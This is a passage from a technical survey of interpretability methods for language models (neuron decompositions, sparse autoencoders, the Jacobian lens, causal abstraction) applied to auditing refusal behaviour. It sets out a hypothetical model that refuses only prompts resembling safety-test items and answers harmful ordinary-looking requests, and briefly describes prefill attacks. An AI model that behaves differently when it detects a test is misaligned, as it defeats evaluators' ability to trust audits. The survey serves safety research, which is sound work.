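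| Model and layer | ROTATE | Better autoencoder baseline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Between 29% and 54% of the channels therefore failed, and some of those that passed probably did so by luck. If the wrong descriptions passed at the chance rate, only about 61% of the descriptions were right in the best layer and 30% in the worst. A channel can fail because it is spurious, because its description is poor, or because it is real but too weak to raise the whole neuron's activation. These cases look the same to an auditor, because each leaves part of the neuron without a predictive explanation.

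These scores also describe the texts that activate a neuron (its input side), not the words it promotes (its output side). To test the output side, the researchers inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt that made the model put it into words. Removing one channel made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. The channels are evidently separable, but the setting is artificial and doesn't show how the neuron affects ordinary text.

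A simpler method treats the top 50 tokens of the plain projection as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons it scored only 0.10 for faithfulness, below chance, so reading further down the list is evidently no substitute for splitting the neuron. In a related check, 97% of the top tokens in ROTATE's channels were outside the top 200 of the plain projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues see this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that direct projection misses. The median is also roughly what randomly picked tokens would have, so the neuron as a whole hardly favors many of the words in its channels.

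ROTATE helps with neurons that have several meanings, but much less with a meaning spread over many neurons. In the calculation above, the refusal direction supplies 0.04% of each neuron's squared length and aligns with the neuron barely more than a random direction would. A single neuron's weights would not reveal that this small part matters. ROTATE also looks only for directions aligned with the vocabulary, so, as the paper notes, it leaves out mechanisms such as entropy neurons. The tests used random neurons, and running the method on known safety neurons would be an obvious next step.

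### Sparse autoencoders and their remainder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Sun and colleagues used to study Gemma 2 2B, give up neurons as the unit altogether. Their unit is the dictionary entry, usually called a feature. An SAE splits an activation vector $x$ into a few features and an error $e$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e$$

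The list $f$ gives each feature's activation. Training keeps $f$ sparse, with most entries at zero, and keeps the error $e$ small. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the features' directions, which researchers can project onto the vocabulary like any other vector. In one widely used set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each SAE has 16,384 features for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. If the model stores rare features in superposition, a dictionary like this should be able to separate them. Researchers could then describe a polysemantic neuron as a mixture of features that are individually easier to interpret.

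The error $e$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained, and its effect on the model can be large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as a version trained with 10% of the computing power. The last stages of training bring only small gains, so this doesn't mean the model lost 90% of its ability. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a similar setback raised the prediction error from 2.71 to 2.99. But an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of rare behavior. If $e$ contained something the model needs only for unusual harmful requests, losing it would hardly change the average.

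The features a dictionary does capture can also be hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues studied features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which sparse training is meant to discourage. When they removed the directions these features occupy from the model's activations and trained a new SAE, almost no such features appeared. Removing the same number of sparse features didn't have this effect. The frequently active features therefore reflect something in the model, and more training wouldn't get rid of them.

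The number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the analyst chooses. With a larger dictionary, training can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues tested transcoders, which are related to SAEs and use a sparse dictionary to approximate a layer's computation. They found that the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A single "refusal feature" in a small dictionary might therefore become dozens of features in a large one.

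In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that even SAE features can work better in groups. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about capitals, translations and verbs, and linked features in neighboring layers whose activations rose and fell together. The linked features formed clusters for concepts such as China and for relations such as "capital city". Ablating the China cluster and amplifying the Nigeria cluster changed the model's answer to a question about China's capital from "Beijing" to "Abuja".

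For questions about countries, swapping the country this way gave the intended answer 96% of the time. Swapping the verb worked only 48% of the time, and changing both the verb and the operation, such as forming the past tense, worked 19% of the time. The clusters captured concepts and relations more completely than single features did.

Searching the published descriptions of individual features would not have revealed these clusters. None of the clusters from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some clusters for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. For country facts, Deng and colleagues therefore identified clusters by ablating them and seeing how the answers changed. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "refusal" could likewise miss the features that produce refusals.

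Some directions may not have a describable meaning. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses "ID" vectors, which a model can use to track what belongs together. In a text where Anna has a knife and Tom has a loaf, the same arbitrary tag could mark both Anna and the knife. The tag matters a great deal for answering questions about the text, but it doesn't stand for anything in the input or output. A method that keeps only directions with a recognizable meaning would discard it.

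Even a perfectly identified feature can have misleading top tokens. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features share dimensions, the connections between them must too. Some of the measured connections between a feature and the output tokens are therefore side effects of the overlap and do nothing useful for the model. In a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful connections were positive in both of two separately trained copies, while the side effects differed between them. In more realistic toy networks, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones didn't cleanly separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary, but they suggest checking a strange list of top tokens by seeing whether the same tokens appear for the matching feature in a second model.

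### Breaking up the weights

SAEs describe the results of a computation, and their dictionaries can take a form that the original network couldn't. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, break up the weights that do the computing instead. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece responds to one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations in superposition. An extra component holds the remainder, so it and the pieces sum exactly to the original weights.

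A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token. Training pushes these estimates down so that the model needs as few pieces as possible. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when the method removes the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, in any combination. Training tests random combinations and ones chosen by an adversarial search to do the most damage.

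The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Many had a recognizable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to an opening bracket. Most of the attention pieces they examined spanned several heads, so examining the heads one by one would have revealed only fragments of each piece. The number of pieces in use stayed about the same when they allowed eight times as many, which suggests that the method avoids feature splitting.

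The researchers also used the pieces to show how ordinary masking can misjudge which parts matter. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" when all the others are switched off. Six were enough, and they seemed to explain the whole prediction, since some carry the information that "princess" is female and others respond to the verb "lost" by promoting a pronoun. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

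But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversarial search could switch some of the discarded pieces partly back on. A search for a set that could withstand this interference kept 150 pieces. The other 144 include pieces that suppress competing predictions. The small set had left out both those pieces and the predictions they suppress.

If one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged. A search that removes them together will therefore miss both, even though removing just one shifts the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research that looks for small subnetworks by masking everything else. A small set of refusal components found this way could be enough to produce a refusal but still leave out most of what keeps the refusal stable in the full model.

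The larger set isn't a final count either, because the adversarial search could still push the probability of "her" down to 0.443 with all 150 pieces protected. Across the whole model, the decomposition withstood 20 steps of adversarial search fairly well but broke down completely at 160. Requiring full robustness could be too strict, because an adversary can combine tiny, normally irrelevant effects into a large one. The researchers don't know how much robustness a faithful explanation needs, so the number of parts that count as important depends partly on how hard someone tries to disturb the rest.

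Some of the pieces are polysemantic too. One in the chain that starts from "princess" responds to female names and text about women, but also to unrelated material, much of it apparently scientific. With only the pieces that the method classifies as needed, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8% to 12% of its training, so this approach also leaves some of the model's behavior unexplained. The model is also far too small, and its training too basic, to have a safety behavior like refusal. The experiment shows that a better choice of unit can make parts of a network readable, but not whether the neurons behind a refusal would become readable in the same way.

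## Other ways of reading activations, and what they leave unread

Bushnaq and colleagues changed the unit being interpreted. Researchers can also keep the unit and change the readout, the method that turns an internal state or weight into something readable. A component that looks meaningless under one readout can make sense under another. For example, an entropy neuron has uninformative top tokens but a clear effect on the norm of the residual stream.

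The reader matters too. A list of Chinese tokens doesn't help an auditor who reads only English.

Whether a component is legible therefore depends on the readout and the reader. One way to measure legibility is to ask readers to predict a component's behavior on new inputs, with and without the readout. If they are right 50% of the time without a neuron's top tokens and 52% of the time with them, the top tokens barely make the neuron legible to those readers, however neat the list looks. Chen and colleagues' ten lists suggest that people can't interpret the safety neurons from their top tokens, but a better readout might help.

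### How the Jacobian lens works

The most thoroughly tested new readout is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ rises slightly, every number in the final layer's stream may change a little in response. The Jacobian lists the rate of change for each pair of numbers, so for a stream of $d$ numbers it is a $d \times d$ matrix. The researchers built the lens in four steps:

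1. They ran the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
2. For each position $t$ in a passage, they calculated how a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ would affect the final state at that position and at every later position $t'$.
3. They averaged these Jacobians over all positions and passages, which gave one fixed matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer.
4. To read a new state, they multiplied it by $J_\ell$, then normalized and unembedded the result as the model does with its final state.

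In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. $J_\ell$ is computed directly from the model's derivatives, whereas the tuned lens's matrix is trained to match the model's final predictions.

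Averaging over texts separates what a state represents from what the model does with it in one text. Suppose a direction in the stream stands for "spider". In four out of five texts, a small push along it raises the logit of "spider" at some later point by 2 units. In the fifth text, which asks about legs, the push raises the logit of "8" by 4 units instead. The average effect is 1.6 units for "spider" and 0.8 for "8", so the direction reads as "spider" even when the model is about to answer "8".

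Something similar happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers replaced the state's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the model answered "6". They repeated this on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

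The older lenses were worse at finding such hidden steps. On a question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model onward. The logit lens found "Mars", but in earlier layers it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions for the hidden steps changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either older lens's directions.

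The Jacobian lens is of limited use at both ends of the network. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readouts are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain anything expressible in words that the lens fails to find. In the last few layers, it mainly shows the next token, and all three lenses agree.

A researcher could project the output vector of one of Chen and colleagues' safety neurons with $W_U J_\ell$ instead of $W_U$, which would account for the average response of later layers. But most of the ten neurons are near the end of the network, where the two projections would probably give similar lists if Llama 2 resembles Sonnet 4.5. The new lens is more likely to help with safety neurons in the middle of the network.

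### A small part of the state with a large effect on reports

Each token has its own lens vector at each layer, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can reproduce practically any state. To single out what the vocabulary expresses well, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time, and only in positive amounts:

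$$h = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i + e, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $v_i$ is the lens vector of token $i$, $S$ is the chosen set of tokens, and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space is the set of states that such a sum can produce exactly. For any other state, the closest sum is its J-space part, and $e$ is the rest. The limit on the number of vectors is the main restriction in this definition. In a plane, two vectors that point in different directions can be combined to reach any point, but using one vector at a time, in positive amounts, reaches only the points along two rays.

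In Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The J-space part of the vectors for individual concepts made up a similar share, a median of 6–7% of the variance. The researchers obtained each concept's vector by taking the model's state when asked to talk about the concept and subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts.

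This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model silently picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Before it answered, the researchers replaced either the J-space part of the item's vector or the rest of the vector with the corresponding part of another item's vector. They ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, swapping the hidden step.

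| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: replacement among the model's top five outputs | Two-step question: replacement's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens' own lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept's vector | 5% | 28% |

The naming result follows partly from the method, because the researchers defined lens vectors by their effect on output words. They also scaled all the changes in that experiment to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance normally has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the scaling enlarged it relative to the rest. The 59% therefore measures how strongly the model responds to these directions rather than how much of the normal report depends on them.

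The two-step questions are better evidence that the J-space does more than prepare words for output, since the model never outputs the hidden step. The 28% shows that the rest of the vector also matters there, but most of its effect seems to pass through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the 28% fell to 6%.

Later MLP layers also amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but they amplify the output vectors of single neurons no more than they amplify random directions. This fits the idea that a meaning is often spread over many neurons.

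### What survives without the J-space

To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to output next, so the removal would affect internal computation more than output. They then gave the model fourteen tasks.

The strongest version of the ablation reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero. The ablation barely affected sentiment classification, grammaticality judgments, multiple-choice questions or extracting answers from a passage. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

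Ablating the J-space badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Recognizing a correct answer among several options seems to need the J-space less than producing one.

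A second experiment shows that a word can appear in the lens without affecting the task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks.

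None of the fourteen tasks involved refusing harmful requests, so any conclusion about refusal is an inference. If a model decides to refuse much as it classifies sentiment, by matching a request against familiar kinds of harm, removing the J-space would probably not change the decision. The lens might then show nothing relevant, or it might show "dangerous" even though that representation didn't influence the refusal, as with "Spanish" when the model continued the passage.

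Refusals should depend more on the J-space when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. A request for a bomb recipe is openly harmful, but a request for two ordinary chemicals may be harmful only because of what they produce together. One could test this by removing the J-space and comparing refusals of openly harmful requests with refusals of requests whose harm takes two steps to recognize. If the inference is right, refusals of the second kind should fall much further.

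Some evidence suggests that models internally represent judgments about danger as words. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the post-trained model was still processing the message. With a safe dose, it showed "safe" and "safely". In the base model, the lens showed only words such as "pain" and "feels". *Silent Alarm* (2026) builds a measure from such readouts to compare how well models recognize danger. It finds layers where the readouts separate harmful from harmless prompts, but cautions that this doesn't prove those layers cause refusal. The measure also relies on a fixed list of words, so it misses recognition that the model expresses in other ways.

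*J-Anchor* (2026) uses the lens to defend against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's response to push it into complying. The method finds directions for refusal and harmfulness with the lens, then strengthens the refusal directions when the forced opening has weakened them. As with a successful patch, success here would show that these directions can produce refusals, but not that the model normally relies on them when it refuses.

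### Criticisms of the lens

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. In a public review, one of them accepts the central finding that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and considers the swaps on multi-step questions strong evidence. The reviewer is more cautious about the lens, because averaging derivatives over ordinary text is a crude way to find a concept's direction, and expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. The reviewer recommends using the lens to form hypotheses about a model's behavior and other methods to confirm them.

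The reviewer's team also reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open-weight model, with a lens built from only 25 passages. On ambiguous sentences, they found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the readout. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for such phrases, while an English-centered vocabulary generally doesn't. If other models represent the same idea, their lenses may be unable to show it. Even in Claude, "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot", because the full word takes several tokens.

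Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues list further problems. A readout is an unordered collection of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without showing how the model relates them. They also can't make sense of the top tokens in some positions and layers, even where the lens usually works. They don't know whether these tokens are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content that they fail to recognize.

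In an independent test, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Building the lens from 150 passages instead of 30 didn't help. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which is more surprising because it averages over future outputs.

This failure is only limited evidence against the lens, which isn't meant to predict upcoming tokens. In Sonnet 4.5, it was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network, but better at finding hidden steps. The GPT-2 experiment didn't test hidden steps, and models this small may not take many. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the new lens will improve readouts in every model, particularly the small ones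 used in much of the research on top tokens.

A mathematical criticism comes from Alibaba. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask what the average of many Jacobians actually estimates. Let $f$ be the function that turns a middle-layer state $h$ into the average final state over the current and later positions. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then

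$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope from an ordinary linear regression of $f(h)$ on $h$. This complicates the contrast between a causal Jacobian lens and a correlational tuned lens, because with Gaussian states, a regression that predicted the same average would produce the same matrix as the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens would still differ because it predicts the next-token distribution instead.

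Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the average derivative and the regression slope can be far apart. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in 10% of texts and 0 in the rest, and later layers square it. The derivative of $h^2$ is $2h$, which averages 0.2. But the output rises from 0 to 1 whenever the feature does, so the regression slope is 1, five times as large. Superposition requires features like this one, which are usually zero. A whole state adds up many features and may be closer to Gaussian than any one of them, so the example probably overstates the typical error.

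In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from non-Gaussian states and from curvature in $f$ both shrink toward the end of the network, which could explain why readouts in early layers are noisy. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the sensitivity, so they rebuilt the lens from only the most sensitive pairs. Using the top 20% raised the average number of places in a prompt where the expected concept appeared among the top ten tokens from 18.7 to 22.1, while using the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. The improvement did not extend to multi-step questions, where the count stayed about the same. The work is still in progress, and so far it refines the lens more than it undermines it.

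### Descriptions in whole sentences

Some readouts avoid the single-token limit by producing phrases or sentences. Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, do this with two models. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat h$$

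Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor produce an $\hat h$ close to $h$. Only the text passes between the two models, so it has to carry information about the activation. A description can also express relations that a list of tokens can't, such as who is threatening whom.

The information in a description doesn't have to match what its sentences mean. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a sailor whenever an activation contains a certain pattern related to legal language. If the reconstructor learns to turn "sailor" back into that pattern, the reconstruction will be accurate even though the description is false. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues point to this risk of confabulation, which arises because the two models train together and can adapt to each other. A person reading one fluent sentence can't tell which words have their ordinary meaning and which have a meaning that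 only the two models share.

Their own alternative, the oracle lens, reduces the risk by training the reconstructor first and then freezing it. The reconstructor maps phrases to directions associated with the model saying them, and a second model learns to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation. On the Tylenol message, the phrases included "that's dangerous!", which is easier to interpret than a list of separate words. But the reconstruction is less complete. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that weights all directions equally.

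Different readouts can also disagree, with no obvious way to tell which is right. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The natural-language autoencoder's output indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens showed no tokens specific to Russian at those early positions. The autoencoder may have detected something that the lens can't express, or it may have produced a false explanation that fits the strange reply. A researcher could test this by changing the supposed representation and checking whether the model still answers in Russian.

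### A count that never becomes a word

Some computations are hard to read because they don't use words, even though people can understand them. For example, to continue text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues described the representation of this count as a manifold, the mathematical term for a smooth curve or surface.

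A toy version shows how a curve can do the job. Represent a count $c$ as a point on a circle, at an angle of $2\pi c/200$, and represent the line width $w$ in the same way. The dot product of the two points is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(w-c)}{200}\right)$$

The product approaches 1 as the line fills up. A neuron with a threshold of 0.99 starts firing about four characters before the limit and can promote a line break. Anyone who knows the formula can predict when the neuron fires. But the points on the circle needn't resemble the directions for "forty" or "fifty", so their top tokens could be anything.

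Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude uses number words for this task, using eleven passages and three kinds of instruction. In one passage, the model continued the text and broke the line in about the right place, yet the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. Replacing every lens vector for a number in the forties with the vector for the corresponding number in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions and the model answered "46", which the same replacement changed to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from "F" to "S".

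The model can therefore hold the same information in two forms, but the lens reveals only one of them. An auditor who used the lens to look for numbers while the model was wrapping lines would wrongly conclude that it wasn't counting.

This separation also occurs with other properties of text. A past-tense sentence strongly activated a linear probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The probe still responded strongly after the researchers removed its J-space part. The opposite happened when they told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. The word "python" rose in the lens's list, but the activation of a probe for real Python code hardly changed.

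Representations without meaningful vocabulary projections are probably common. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split Sonnet 4.5's activations into features and checked how many had lens readouts concentrated on a few tokens. The share peaked at about 15% when they excluded features that simply promote the next word. Many of the others track details such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation. The top tokens for these features are unrelated to their roles, but the texts that activate the features make those roles clear.

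A safety mechanism could take a similar form. For example, a model might keep a running estimate of how risky a conversation has become and refuse once it passes a threshold. Such a mechanism would be harder to find than the character count. Researchers knew in advance that line wrapping requires a count, so they could vary the line length and look for whatever changed with it. Nobody has an equally precise account of the quantity a model tracks when it decides whether to refuse.

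## What counts as an explanation of a safety behavior

Researchers can still say a good deal about why a model refuses, even without knowing exactly what quantity it tracks. Their explanations come in four kinds, which let an auditor predict different things:

| Kind of explanation | Example | What an auditor can predict from it |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | "Refusal depends on these 100 neurons" | Changing these neurons will change refusals on similar prompts |
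| Functional description | "These neurons fire on harmful requests and make a later attention head carry the result forward" | When the neurons will fire on new text, and what will change downstream |
| Matched algorithm | "The model judges the harm, checks for a legitimate reason, then decides" | The response to a new request, and the effect of changing one step |
| Formal bound | "The model refuses at least 99% of the requests in this set" | The refusal rate on that set, but not the reason for it |

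A formal bound can give the strongest guarantee about a model's behavior while offering little or no insight into it. For example, someone can find a model's exact accuracy on a finite set of inputs by running it on every one, without understanding anything about how it works.

### Two models that pass the same test

Suppose models H and T both refuse every harmful request in a safety test and answer every harmless one. In both, ablating the same 100 MLP neurons stops the refusals, and copying those neurons' activations into a less safe model makes it refuse. The neurons have the same output vectors in both models, so their vocabulary projections have the same meaningless top tokens.

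The models differ only in what makes the neurons fire. The neurons fire in response to harm in model H and, in model T, to anything that looks like a safety test, meaning a single blunt sentence with no context and no reason for asking. The test cannot distinguish the two models because all its harmful requests look like test items and all its harmless ones look like ordinary messages.

| Request | Part of the test? | Model H | Model T |
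|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, looks like a test item | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, looks ordinary | Yes | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful, looks ordinary | No | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, looks like a test item | No | Answers | Refuses |

Localization can't distinguish the two models, because it correctly identifies the 100 neurons in both. More careful ablations on the same prompts would only confirm that result.

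A functional description can distinguish the two models, but only if the analyst tries prompts outside the test. In both models, the test prompts that activate the neurons most are harmful, so "fires on harmful requests" seems to fit both. The description fails for model T when the analyst tries a blunt but harmless question, such as how to kill a Python process, or a harmful request in the middle of a long work email.

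The other two kinds of explanation have the same weakness. The algorithm "refuse if the request is harmful" matches both models on the test prompts, and a proof that the model refuses all the harmful test prompts would hold for both. Either would expose model T if it also covered harmful requests that look ordinary.

An auditor could find the problem without interpretability by sending model T such a request. But the auditor first has to guess which sign the model responds to, and a prompt written for an audit may contain other signs that nobody has noticed. Tracing what activates the neurons could reveal a sign the auditor hadn't thought of.

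A variant of model T that refused only requests that were both harmful and test-like would be harder to detect, because it would answer the Python question normally. It would differ from model H only on harmful requests that don't look like a test, which an auditor may find the hardest to write.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger and colleagues propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to rule out plausible explanations unrelated to a model's internal workings. The algorithm must produce the same outputs as the network, each of its intermediate steps must correspond to something in the network, and changing a step must have the same effect as changing what it corresponds to.

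Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

$$B_1 = (x_1 = x_2), \qquad B_2 = (x_3 = x_4), \qquad \text{answer} = (B_1 = B_2)$$

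In a small hand-built network for this task, two hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Their values are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$, so an analyst can map the units to $B_1$ by checking whether the values are equal.

To test the match, the analyst uses an interchange intervention, which is activation patching done on the network and the algorithm at once:

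1. Run both on a base input, such as (3, 3, 5, 8). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. Run both on a source input whose first pair differs, such as (2, 7, 4, 4).
3. Copy the two hidden units from the source run into the base run, and copy $B_1$ in the algorithm.
4. Compare the outputs. Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm answers "yes", and the network should too.

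The share of such interventions on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. In a perfect match, every permitted intervention $i$ on the network $L$ has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ on the algorithm $H$, and the map $\tau$ translates one result into the other:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

In trained networks, variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. In a network trained on the same task, researchers found no group of neurons that matched $B_1$ directly, but they did find a match after rotating the activation space so that each variable had its own directions. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by training it to make the interventions succeed.

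This approach can be used to study refusal even when the neurons involved have meaningless top tokens, because it doesn't use vocabulary projections. If a combination of 1,000 such neurons behaves like the variable "this request is harmful" under intervention, the combination has a role that people can understand. But the training searches for a map that makes a chosen algorithm fit the network, so it may find one even when the network works differently.

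### When almost any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is unavoidable if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
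- Every layer has some possible state that leads to each output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each hidden state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After an intervention, the map can move the network to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The analyst then attributes to the network computation that the map performs.

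The experiments show that such maps can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the earlier experiments on GPT-2. Non-linear maps matched an algorithm to randomly initialized models with 100% accuracy, and also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly throughout training. The fit of rotations followed the model's actual progress much more closely.

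However, the learned map failed when the training and test prompts used different names. Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply to the theorem on this kind of generalization. They accept that a network may count as implementing almost any algorithm, but argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system does in cases nobody has observed. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing relations, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A map that fits only the original examples gives no basis for predictions about new ones.

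An auditor can apply this reply by fitting the map on one set of requests and checking it on requests of a different kind. But the new requests must include harmful ones that don't look like test items. Otherwise, a harm variable fitted to model T could generalize perfectly to new topics and languages just because all the harmful requests still looked like test items.

Maps can mislead even when only simple ones are allowed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". Pythia-1B has a direction that separates sentences by the subject's gender and an unrelated one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A map can join the two, so that copying the "gender" value from one sentence to another also moves the model's state along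 the verb direction. They found such a map by adding a linear transformation of only two dimensions to the usual rotation, and when they intervened using this map, the model appeared to follow the rule.

Sutter and colleagues found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A map of the same type seemed to locate the variable for carrying a one. Changing that variable changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as it should. But removing both dimensions involved lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, so addition hardly seems to depend on them. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the loss.

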